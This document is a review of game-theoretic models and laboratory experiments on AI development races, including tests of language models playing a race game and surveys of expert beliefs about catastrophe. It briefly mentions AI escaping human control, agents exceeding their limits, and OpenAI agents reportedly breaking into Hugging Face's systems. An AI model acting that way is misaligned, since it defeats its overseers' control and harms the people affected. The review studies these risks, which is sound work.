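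Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to draw level, and the leader chooses when to slow down and let it do so. Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the safety threshold, advance at speed *g* if they are at it, and pause if they are slightly above it. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

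Whether racing or pacing is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the safety threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is below 0.5. Both are equilibria from 0.5 to 1, and only pacing is an equilibrium above 1.

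The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*). Profits grow at a rate of 1 when both firms race and 0.5 when both pace. A hazard of 0.5 offsets the extra growth, and below that level both firms earn more by racing. Either firm can secure the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so no agreement to pace forever can hold. The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*) × *α*, the growth a firm gains by racing while its rival's speed stays the same. Above it, a leader on the safety threshold would slow down for a time even against a rival that never stops racing.

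Firms must discount the future heavily for racing below the lower cutoff to be the only possible outcome when strategies can depend on the whole history of play. In this example, the discount rate and the effective hazard must add up to more than 5. Their sum does not exceed 5 at the discount rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use in their illustrations.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.45, firms could then sustain only pacing, whereas before they could sustain only racing. Patience also helps if the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages.

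More surprisingly, the closer the commercial contest comes to being constant-sum, the less shared risk it takes to give both firms a reason to prefer pacing. If *β* rose from 1 to 1.9, almost as high as *α*, nearly everything one firm gained would come at the other's expense, so racing together would hardly raise anyone's profits. The lower cutoff would therefore fall from 0.5 to 0.05, while the upper cutoff would stay the same.

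### The threat of renewed racing

To see what the ability to respond adds, suppose first that each firm must choose one speed forever, that the hazard is 0.9 whenever the frontier is above safety, and that the discount rate is 3. A profit that grows at rate *a* is then worth 1/(3 + hazard − *a*) times current profit.

| A firm's payoff | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 0.400 | 0.256 |
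| It races | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but a firm gets the payoff of 0.417 only if its rival keeps pacing while the firm pulls ahead. If the rival responds at once by racing, the firm gets 0.345, less than the 0.400 from continuing to pace.

Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can hold each other to the pace by threatening to race forever after any departure from it. The threat is credible because a firm whose rival has started racing gets 0.345 by joining in and 0.256 by holding back. For hazards up to the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to mutual racing. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, such a shared preference is never enough to sustain cooperation.

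| Constant hazard | One choice forever | Firms can respond at once |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Deadlock | racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | prisoner's dilemma | racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | stag hunt | pacing |

In the middle band, a firm cannot bring about pacing by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is on the safety threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on what the rival does next. If both firms then pace, the leader's total payoff is about 0.370, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race as well and gets 0.340.

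The threat to race deters a rival from breaking the agreement only if racing would hurt that rival, and carrying it out exposes everyone to the disaster that pacing was meant to prevent. Cooperation between firms is not always safe either. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms are patient and the hazard is moderate, there is an equilibrium in which two firms take turns developing beyond the safety threshold, and both earn more than they would by pacing. The firms' common interest in this model is in joint profits, which can be higher when they accept some risk of disaster.

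### Hidden progress

An AI company can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it begins to affect profits and risk.

A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival can react. If the rival then races too, it never catches up. The firm that broke the agreement earns higher profits until a disaster occurs, and a longer lag increases those profits.

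At a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values used above, firms can sustain pacing if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.7 the limit is about 0.20, and at 0.5 it is zero. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing is possible at any lag, because a firm would gain nothing by racing alone even if its rival never noticed. The time units are arbitrary, so these figures illustrate a pattern and can't be read as months. Transparency matters most when the risk is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

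Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company. The paper appeared within weeks of a call by Anthropic's chief executive to "pace the frontier", and Fudenberg and Koh offer such disclosure as one way to do so. Only deployed systems are dangerous in their model, so it leaves out accidents with AI systems that a company is still using internally. Such accidents would make secret racing more dangerous for the firm doing it as well as for everyone else.

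### Two assumptions behind the disagreement

The September model produces restraint because slowing down lowers the risk and because rivals can respond to each other, and neither condition is enough alone. If the risk were the same whatever the firms did, racing together would always be more profitable than pacing together, and even perfect monitoring would not help. If slowing down lowered the risk but no firm could see that its rival had sped up, the middle band would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

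Tan excludes both conditions from the comparison that produces his result. In his formula, safety improves with research time, but he compares leading and following at a single moment, with the same chance of a safe AI in both, so a side that lets its rival lead gains no safety. Deployment ends the game, so the follower cannot respond. His result fits a final sprint in which one irreversible step decides everything and the rival is certain to take it. It is a weaker fit for the years before that, when companies release one model after another and can watch what their rivals do.

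Root's sequence of models for RAND suggests that repeated play is not enough by itself to allow cooperation. Root starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma, then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, then repeated rounds, then preemptive strikes, and each addition makes competition more intense. Root then adds shared risks that accumulate, which could finally allow cooperation.

### When stopping is final

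In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), firms cannot threaten to resume racing. Each firm develops at full speed until it stops, and it can never start again. The danger also differs in that only further development is risky, as if disaster strikes when the frontier crosses some unknown level. The danger therefore ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither develops beyond a certain limit. If its rival stands still, a firm gains from developing further as long as the proportional rise in its profit exceeds the hazard. At the limit, neither firm would gain by continuing alone, so whichever stops first knows that the other will see it and stop too. Competition can still push technology further than a firm without a serious rival would take it. In one example, such a firm would stop after about 1.9 units of development,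 while competing firms could go as far as 3.5, where the hazard is nearly twice as high.

If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, there may be no limit to how long they race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which both firms would do best to stop immediately. Stopping together is worth 10 for each unit of current profit, while racing forever is worth about 1.2. But a firm that stops first remains exposed to the risk and loses ground until its rival notices. If noticing takes more than 15 units of time on average, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though there are also equilibria in which both stop. With faster detection, the race ends in every equilibrium, but each firm would prefer the other to stop first.

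In an extension of this example, each firm thinks its rival might be an irrational type that never stops. If detection takes 2 units of time on average, each firm must think its rival is at least 9% likely to be rational before both can stop together. Below that, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9% and about 17%, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. Above about 17%, two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance of this shrinks towards zero as they become more confident that their rival is rational. These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

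More transparency can do harm in this setting. Suppose each firm thinks its rival is about 8% likely to be rational. If detection takes 3 units of time on average, the two can agree to stop on a fixed date. If it takes only 2, they can't, because each firm loses little by racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so both wait. Coordination becomes possible again only when the average delay is below about 0.56, because a firm can then risk stopping first and expect a rational rival to follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore leave rivals who deeply distrust each other worse off. In the model with reversible speeds, by contrast, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder.

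### Waiting for safer technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race in which states can gain knowledge by waiting. In each period, two states choose whether to deploy the most powerful version of a technology they can build, deploy a weaker version that they understand better, or wait. Their knowledge increases at random through three levels, and at the highest they can deploy without risk. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, but both get −1 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the level of enmity, which is less than 1. As in the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, the catastrophe cost *c* is (1 − *e*)/*e*.

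In one example, two states are level at the middle stage of knowledge. If both wait, one will eventually win safely, and each expects −*e*/2. Deploying the weaker version has a 50% chance of ending the race, including a 5% chance of disaster. A state that deploys it while its rival waits cuts its chance of defeat from 50% to 25%, which is worth *e*/4, but accepts a 5% risk of losing 1. It should wait if *e* is 0.2 or less, which means a catastrophe cost of at least 4. A bad enough shared disaster therefore does deter early deployment here, because waiting leads to a safe technology and not merely to second place.

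Partial progress in safety can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one of the draft's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if that version's risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which a state that is behind waits. Above 20%, there is one in which the leader waits too, and the states deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would make each deployment of the most powerful version safer, but could raise the overall chance of disaster because the states would take risks they had previously avoided. Larger improvements lower the overall risk again.

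The draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* also contradicts the idea that a close race is always the most dangerous. It finds that when enmity is high and the laggard is not far behind, the laggard will gamble on a technology it barely understands. If the laggard catches up, the shared risk falls because it can compete with a version it understands better. In the 2013 model, a close race was more dangerous partly because nobody could wait to learn more.

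A leader might share its knowledge to keep the laggard from gambling. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side does better by keeping it than by returning to the race.

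## Experiments with people and language models

Game-theoretic models of AI races assume that each side works out and plays its best reply. Experimenters have put people, and more recently language models, into simple versions of these games to see what they choose. In the AI race experiments, players can win a prize for beating a rival, but an accident hurts only the player who took the risk. In older experiments about climate change, a disaster hurts every player, but there is no prize for beating a rival.

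### An AI race game

In 2020, The Anh Han and colleagues published a game in which two developers choose between safe and unsafe development each round. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) restate its rules in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. A safe developer pays a cost and advances one step per round. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and advances *s* steps, where *s* is more than 1. Each round, the two share some income in proportion to their speed. The first to complete a set number of steps wins a large prize, or they split it if they finish together. If the winner has ignored safety throughout, a disaster occurs with probability *p*, and whoever took the risk loses everything.

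Suppose that *s* is 1.5 and the prize is much larger than the income from each round. Two unsafe developers split the prize as two safe ones would, but they reach it sooner, so it is worth 1.5 times as much per round. They do worse than two safe developers only if *p* is above 33%. A lone unsafe developer wins the whole prize instead of half, so ignoring safety is the better choice against a safe rival as long as *p* is below 67%. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is between 33% and 67%, and a stag hunt above that.

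Han and colleagues assumed that developers copy strategies that earn more than their own. Unsafe development then spreads when *p* is below about 78%. Above that level, safe development is the better choice against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. When *p* is between 33% and 78%, developers end up ignoring safety even though all of them would be better off if everyone took care. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe the opposite problem in very long races, where the income from each round matters more than a distant prize. When the risk is low, developers in these races are more cautious than is best for the group. Their own simulations suggest that unsafe development is much rarer when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

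### How people played it

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the game into an online experiment. Two participants played rival companies for at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their moves differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

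Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got half each. Winners and tied players, but not losers, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The table shows the expected points in a nine-round race between players who never change their move.

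| Maximum risk | Both safe | One unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 109 for it, 5 for the other | 61 each |
| 60% | 59 each | 49 for it, 5 for the other | 27 each |
| 90% | 59 each | 12 for it, 5 for the other | 7 each |

With these two strategies, the game is a stag hunt when the maximum risk is 60% or 90%. At 10% it is a Deadlock, because both players do slightly better if both are unsafe. But players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, and a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. Over nine rounds, a player who makes one unsafe move against such a rival expects 109 points at a maximum risk of 10%, 103 at 60% and 99 at 90%, compared with 59 for staying safe. The incentive to make one unsafe move therefore hardly depends on the maximum risk.

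Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and 340 finished, 97 of them at a maximum risk of 10%, 104 at 60% and 139 at 90%. From the second round on, these groups chose the unsafe move 64.0%, 55.8% and 56.4% of the time. The data supported neither of the two main hypotheses the researchers had registered before collecting it: that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would be related to how often that person played unsafe.

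The researchers added the 10% version later, after the first results differed from their model's predictions. Participants in that version chose the unsafe move significantly more often. However, 69% of them came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference is no longer statistically significant in a regression that controls for nationality and other characteristics and treats the two players in a pair as linked. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people respond to the size of a private risk.

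The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe move were more than twice as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. This pattern is expected in a stag hunt. But Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance, and they caution that it does not isolate cause and effect, because every move depends on the whole history of the race.

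The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. In the most detailed regression, players who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe if both players had been safe in the previous round, but this result is only just statistically significant. If the player's own last move had been unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe. The effect of falling behind is not significant without a control for the player's first move.

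People's choices also differed from the predictions of the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to interpret the results. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, at its main setting, predicts unsafe moves 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The model comes close to the human data only when its players imitate success much more weakly and often switch strategy at random.

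### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself, and compared the first five rounds with those of the human participants. People chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest, at 54%. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5, while three of Google's Gemini Flash models ranged from 73% to 83%.

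The models also responded differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe move in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% unsafe moves at the lowest risk to 54% at the highest. GPT-5-nano made between 12% and 15% unsafe moves at every risk level.

Each model played much more uniformly than the human group. A clustering algorithm sorted the races into eleven common patterns of moves and positions. The human participants produced all eleven, but every race played by Claude Opus 5 fell into two, both of which begin with a safe move from each player. GPT-5.4-nano's average looked similar to the human one, but its mix of patterns was different, and about half of its races fitted none of the eleven.

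Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in races with more than two companies.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of players grew. Adding players also changed the payoffs, so the comparison is a poor test of crowding. Companies shared a fixed income of 4 points per round, and being safe cost each company 1 point. If all companies were safe, each earned a third of a point per round in a three-player race but lost a fifth of a point in a five-player race. Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and they do not claim to have measured the effect of group size.

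In these larger races, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves more often in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%). When the prompt described the company's executive as tolerant of risk, the pattern reversed, to 50% in last place and 63% in the lead. This may be only because companies that had made more unsafe moves were more likely to be leading.

It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of the seven models, which may do much better.

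The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. The researchers gave several models six descriptions of the company's executive, from very cautious to very tolerant of risk. Moving from the first description to the last raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk was almost uncorrelated with how they played (r = −0.015). The description thus works as an instruction, and the results do not show that the models have a stable attitude to risk.

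### An accident that hurts only the winner

In these experiments, a winner who suffers a setback loses the prize and all its other points, while the loser keeps its points. In a nine-round race, a safe player who loses to an unsafe rival keeps about 5 points, compared with none for a winner who suffers a setback. A setback is therefore hardly worse than defeat for the winner, so the winner's catastrophe cost is close to zero.

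This affects how to interpret the results about falling behind, because a player who is sure to lose can earn more points from unsafe moves without risking a setback, which only a winner can suffer. But if an accident would ruin both sides, a trailing developer that sped up could increase the danger to itself. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they studied private risk and that many real safety failures harm others. Their experiment can show how people compete when haste is personally risky, but not whether fear of a shared disaster would restrain them.

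### A shared loss without a prize

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues asked whether groups will pay to avoid a disaster that would hit every member in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). The players were undergraduates, according to Popular Science (2008). A later replication, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, describes the rules. Six players received €40 each and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had not contributed. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

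If everyone gives €2 per round, the group reaches the target and each player keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each keeps an average of €4 when the probability of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Reaching the target is clearly worthwhile only in the 90% version. But only five of the ten groups in that version succeeded, IPS reported, although Milinski told the agency that "all groups should have made it". Some players stopped contributing in the hope that others would make up the difference.

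Later experiments let players talk about their plans and varied what they knew about the target. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that a known danger threshold can turn the usual prisoner's dilemma of climate negotiations into a coordination game, in which groups almost always avoid disaster. Uncertainty about the size of the damage made little difference, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay caused cooperation to collapse. In Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and groups generally did worse when it was uncertain.

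Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested whether groups still cooperate as the threshold becomes more uncertain. Players in groups of ten made non-binding proposals and pledges, then contributed once by buying up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or a random number from a range centred on 150.

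*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people played a version of Milinski's ten-round game with $40 each. In this version, players also announced a group target and personal pledges, and a group that fell short of the threshold was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

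| Experiment | Group size | Threshold | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues, 90% risk | 6 | €120 | 50% |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | 10 | 150 chips | 80% |
| | 10 | 145 to 155 chips | 40% |
| | 10 | 140 to 160 chips, or a wider range | 0% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | 6 | $120 | 90% |
| | 6 | $0 to $240 | 30% |
| | 6 | $0 to $240, later $84 to $156 | 40% |
| | 6 | $0 to $240, later $108 to $132 | 70% |

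In the uncertain versions of the 2025 experiment, a group counts as successful if it contributed at least $120, the average threshold. Only ten groups played each version of a game, so even the rise in the success rate from 30% to 70% after a precise warning is not statistically significant. Only 20% of the groups that received this warning contributed the $132 that would have ruled out disaster, although that was just $22 per player.

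In 2025, 90% of groups succeeded with a known threshold, compared with half in 2008. Communication may explain the difference, because the average loss was the same in both games but only the later one allowed proposals and pledges. In another experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, the software made three poor players contribute the maximum for three rounds while three rich players gave nothing. Once they could choose, the rich players still gave much less, but groups that could exchange pledges were far more likely to avoid disaster. Pledges were less reliable when the threshold was uncertain. Players tended to pledge less than the group's proposed target required, and then gave less than they had pledged.

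### Why an unknown threshold undermines cooperation

The prices in the chip experiment show how uncertainty changes the incentives. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips, the tenth player can buy ten cheap chips and five expensive ones for €6 and avoid a loss of €15. Buying one chip fewer would save the player €1 but cost €15, so nobody has a reason to cut back if the others are doing their share.

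If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The group can buy only 100 cheap chips, so reducing the danger requires expensive ones. Each extra chip cuts the chance of disaster by about 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and pays the buyer another €0.05. The buyer therefore spends €1 to gain €0.20, while the ten players together gain €2. Everyone would benefit if all of them bought more chips, but each does better by leaving the purchase to the others.

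With a range of 140 to 160, an expensive chip is worth €0.80 to its buyer, less than it costs. With a range of 145 to 155, it is worth €1.55, and buying is worthwhile as long as the others buy too. Buying becomes worthwhile when the range narrows to about 16 chips. This fits the results, in which some groups succeeded with a range of 10 chips and none did with a range of 20. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted such a dividing line between success and failure. Barrett has said, according to Climate Central, that the uncertainty about real climate thresholds can never fall to near zero.

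A similar problem may arise in an AI race, because nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system could escape human control. Neither side would want to take a step that both knew would end in disaster. But if the danger could begin anywhere along a long path, each step adds only a little risk, and half of the harm falls on the rival, so the advantage from one more step can outweigh the extra danger to the side that takes it. The pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold lies, and these experiments suggest it would be harder to sustain if they did not. Better forecasts of dangerous capabilities might help, but the climate experiments suggest they would have to be very precise.

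### Combining the prize and the shared loss

None of these experiments combines a prize for beating a rival with a disaster that ruins both players. A small change to the AI race game would combine the two by letting the winner's setback wipe out both players' money. This change alone would make little difference, because a losing player has few points to lose, so the players would also need something of value that did not depend on the race.

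Suppose that each player started with 100 points and that both lost everything in a setback. At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who were always safe would expect 159 points each, and two who were always unsafe would expect 151. If one was always unsafe and the other always safe, the unsafe player would expect 199 and the safe player 95. The game would change from a Deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma. If each player started with more than about 500 points, five times the prize, it would become a stag hunt. By varying the starting sum, an experimenter could test whether a larger loss from catastrophe leads people to hold back, and how much they need to trust each other before they do.

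### From participants to firms and states

The percentages in these experiments are weak evidence of how often a company or a government would take a risk. The participants were students, members of a university community or people recruited online. They decided alone and within minutes, without advisers, voters or shareholders. The prize in the AI race was £2, and nobody could lose more than the experimenters had provided. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but they would also make winning more attractive, so it is unclear which way the results would change.

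Comparisons between versions of a game are more useful, because the experimenters can change one rule and keep the rest. The collapse of cooperation under an uncertain threshold also follows from the payoffs, so it does not depend on anything peculiar to students. A state in the same position would face the same incentive to let others contribute instead. A laboratory game cannot show whether states are in that position. States can also do things that participants could not, such as inspecting each other's facilities or punishing a country that breaks its word.

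Language models are cheap to test in thousands of races, so they are useful for finding flaws in an experiment's design before people take part. They are poor substitutes for the people who run companies and governments, because one sentence in the prompt can switch a model from almost always choosing safely to almost always choosing unsafely. That sensitivity would also matter if a government or company relied on a language model for advice in a real race, because the advice could depend on how an official happened to describe the situation.

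## What experts and officials believe about the payoffs

Officials and company leaders have to estimate their payoffs, unlike players in a laboratory game, whose payoffs are set by the experimenters. Which game they think they are in depends mainly on how much they think a race adds to the risk of a loss of control, and how bad they think defeat would be compared with a loss of control. Researchers have surveyed experts about the risk several times, though not in quite the terms the game requires. There are many arguments about how bad defeat would be, but almost no measurements.

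### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version of the question, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* lists those results as "coming soon".

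A more recent survey covers people closer to government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 111 American national security practitioners, surveyed between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, conducted the survey in partnership with the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in expert predictions. "Catastrophe" meant at least 10 million deaths, according to the think tank's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

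*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds. The study had 272 participants from around the world.

| Respondents | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at any date | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 111 US practitioners, 2026 | AI operates outside human control within ten years | median 33%, middle half from 15% to 75% |
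| The same practitioners | AI causes a catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths by 2050 | 40% of them said 5% or more; a quarter said 10% or more |
| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |

The press release also says that 33% of the practitioners expect AI to escape human control, but in the full report, 33% is the median probability they gave for that outcome.

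Survey results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people arriving at a talk at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a slightly altered version of the extinction question. The practitioners' survey may also lean towards the worried, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks and had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned against building superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite bias in surveys of AI researchers, who may be unusually optimistic about what their field can achieve.

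Experts also disagree about how capable AI will become. In a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, according to the same review, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30%. People who differ that much about capabilities are unlikely to agree about the dangers. Expert views can also become outdated quickly. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the practitioners' survey closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face, as the survey's lead author pointed out at the launch event.

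### Catastrophe and shared ruin

The outcomes in these surveys range from a financial loss to extinction. A cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone, and both sides in an AI race would survive it. Ten million deaths would be a historic disaster, but that is about one person in 800, and the rivals could still compete. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set their own threshold for a catastrophe at 100 million deaths or something comparably bad.

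An extremely bad outcome may not be bad for everyone, either. The Delphi list of risks includes the centralisation of power, which the party that gained the power might consider a win. A permanent dictatorship by the winner of the race could also count as "severe disempowerment" of most of humanity, but in the game it is a win for one side and a loss for the other. If respondents had such outcomes in mind, their answers overstate the risk of shared catastrophe and partly reflect a fear of losing.

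Many of the practitioners seem to think that AI could escape human control without killing millions. About 87% put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 10% or more, but 60% put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 below 5%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% of them gave both answers. They may still expect serious harm, since 39% ranked the gradual surrender of human agency to AI among the top three threats. But using their 33% in a model where every loss of control ruins both sides would still be a mistake.

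These figures are also hard to use in the game, because a side choosing between racing and restraint needs to know how much its choice changes the risk, and a survey that asks for the total risk does not measure that. The Delphi study comes closest, because its participants considered two futures. If business continued as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic mitigations, the number fell to five, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. These experts evidently believe that the risk depends on what people do. But mitigation is not the same as a slowdown, so their answers do not show how much danger a race would add.

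### The view that the risk is small or manageable

Half of the AI researchers who answered the extinction question put the probability at 5% or less. A vocal minority of the national security practitioners rejected the framing in terms of AGI and superintelligence, and doubted both where the technology was heading and whether it would repay the investment. For someone with that view, the race resembles an ordinary contest over a useful technology.

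A more common position in Washington is that the risk is real but good policy can contain it. In a June 2024 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, called catastrophic risks "manageable with proactive and informed policy measures" (CNAS 2024). It recommended better testing of AI models, international safety measures, and preparations for AI catastrophes abroad that might affect the United States. In November 2025, CNAS (2025) warned against "policies built solely on speculative fears", but also against letting an AI-driven disaster derail progress. It described risk management as a prerequisite for progress.

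If that is right, the models of a race are wrong in their basic assumption that precautions slow developers down. A precaution that causes no delay is worth taking even during a race, so each side would adopt it without an agreement. This is plausible for many kinds of testing, because a developer whose product fails badly will lose customers and time. It is less plausible when a test takes months, or when the right response to the result is to withhold the system.

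The practitioners were also unsure whether anyone could manage the risks. They commonly complained that the government lacked its own capacity to test AI systems. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether operators could detect an AI agent that exceeded its limits and restore safe behaviour, 48% said this depended entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible.

Other statements rank the dangers without estimating them. The US Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calls Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Because a risk combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, a person could agree with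 either statement while believing that a loss of control would be far worse than defeat but very unlikely. The statements therefore don't show how bad the department or the firm thinks a catastrophe would be. The department was also writing about military adoption of AI, where imperfect alignment may mean an unreliable tool rather than a loss of control.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

The case for racing is strongest if defeat is permanent. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the argument, AGI could do most or all work, so a state that controlled it would innovate and grow its economy much faster than its rivals, and could use that lead to gain military superiority. An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that makes AI better, might turn a lead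 of a few months into a very large one.

More than half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). At ten times the normal speed, a six-month lead would amount to five years of ordinary progress.

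Five years of progress would be a great military asset, but an advantage is "decisive" here only if it is enough to dominate everyone else. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. A lead in software might disappear before the factories were finished.

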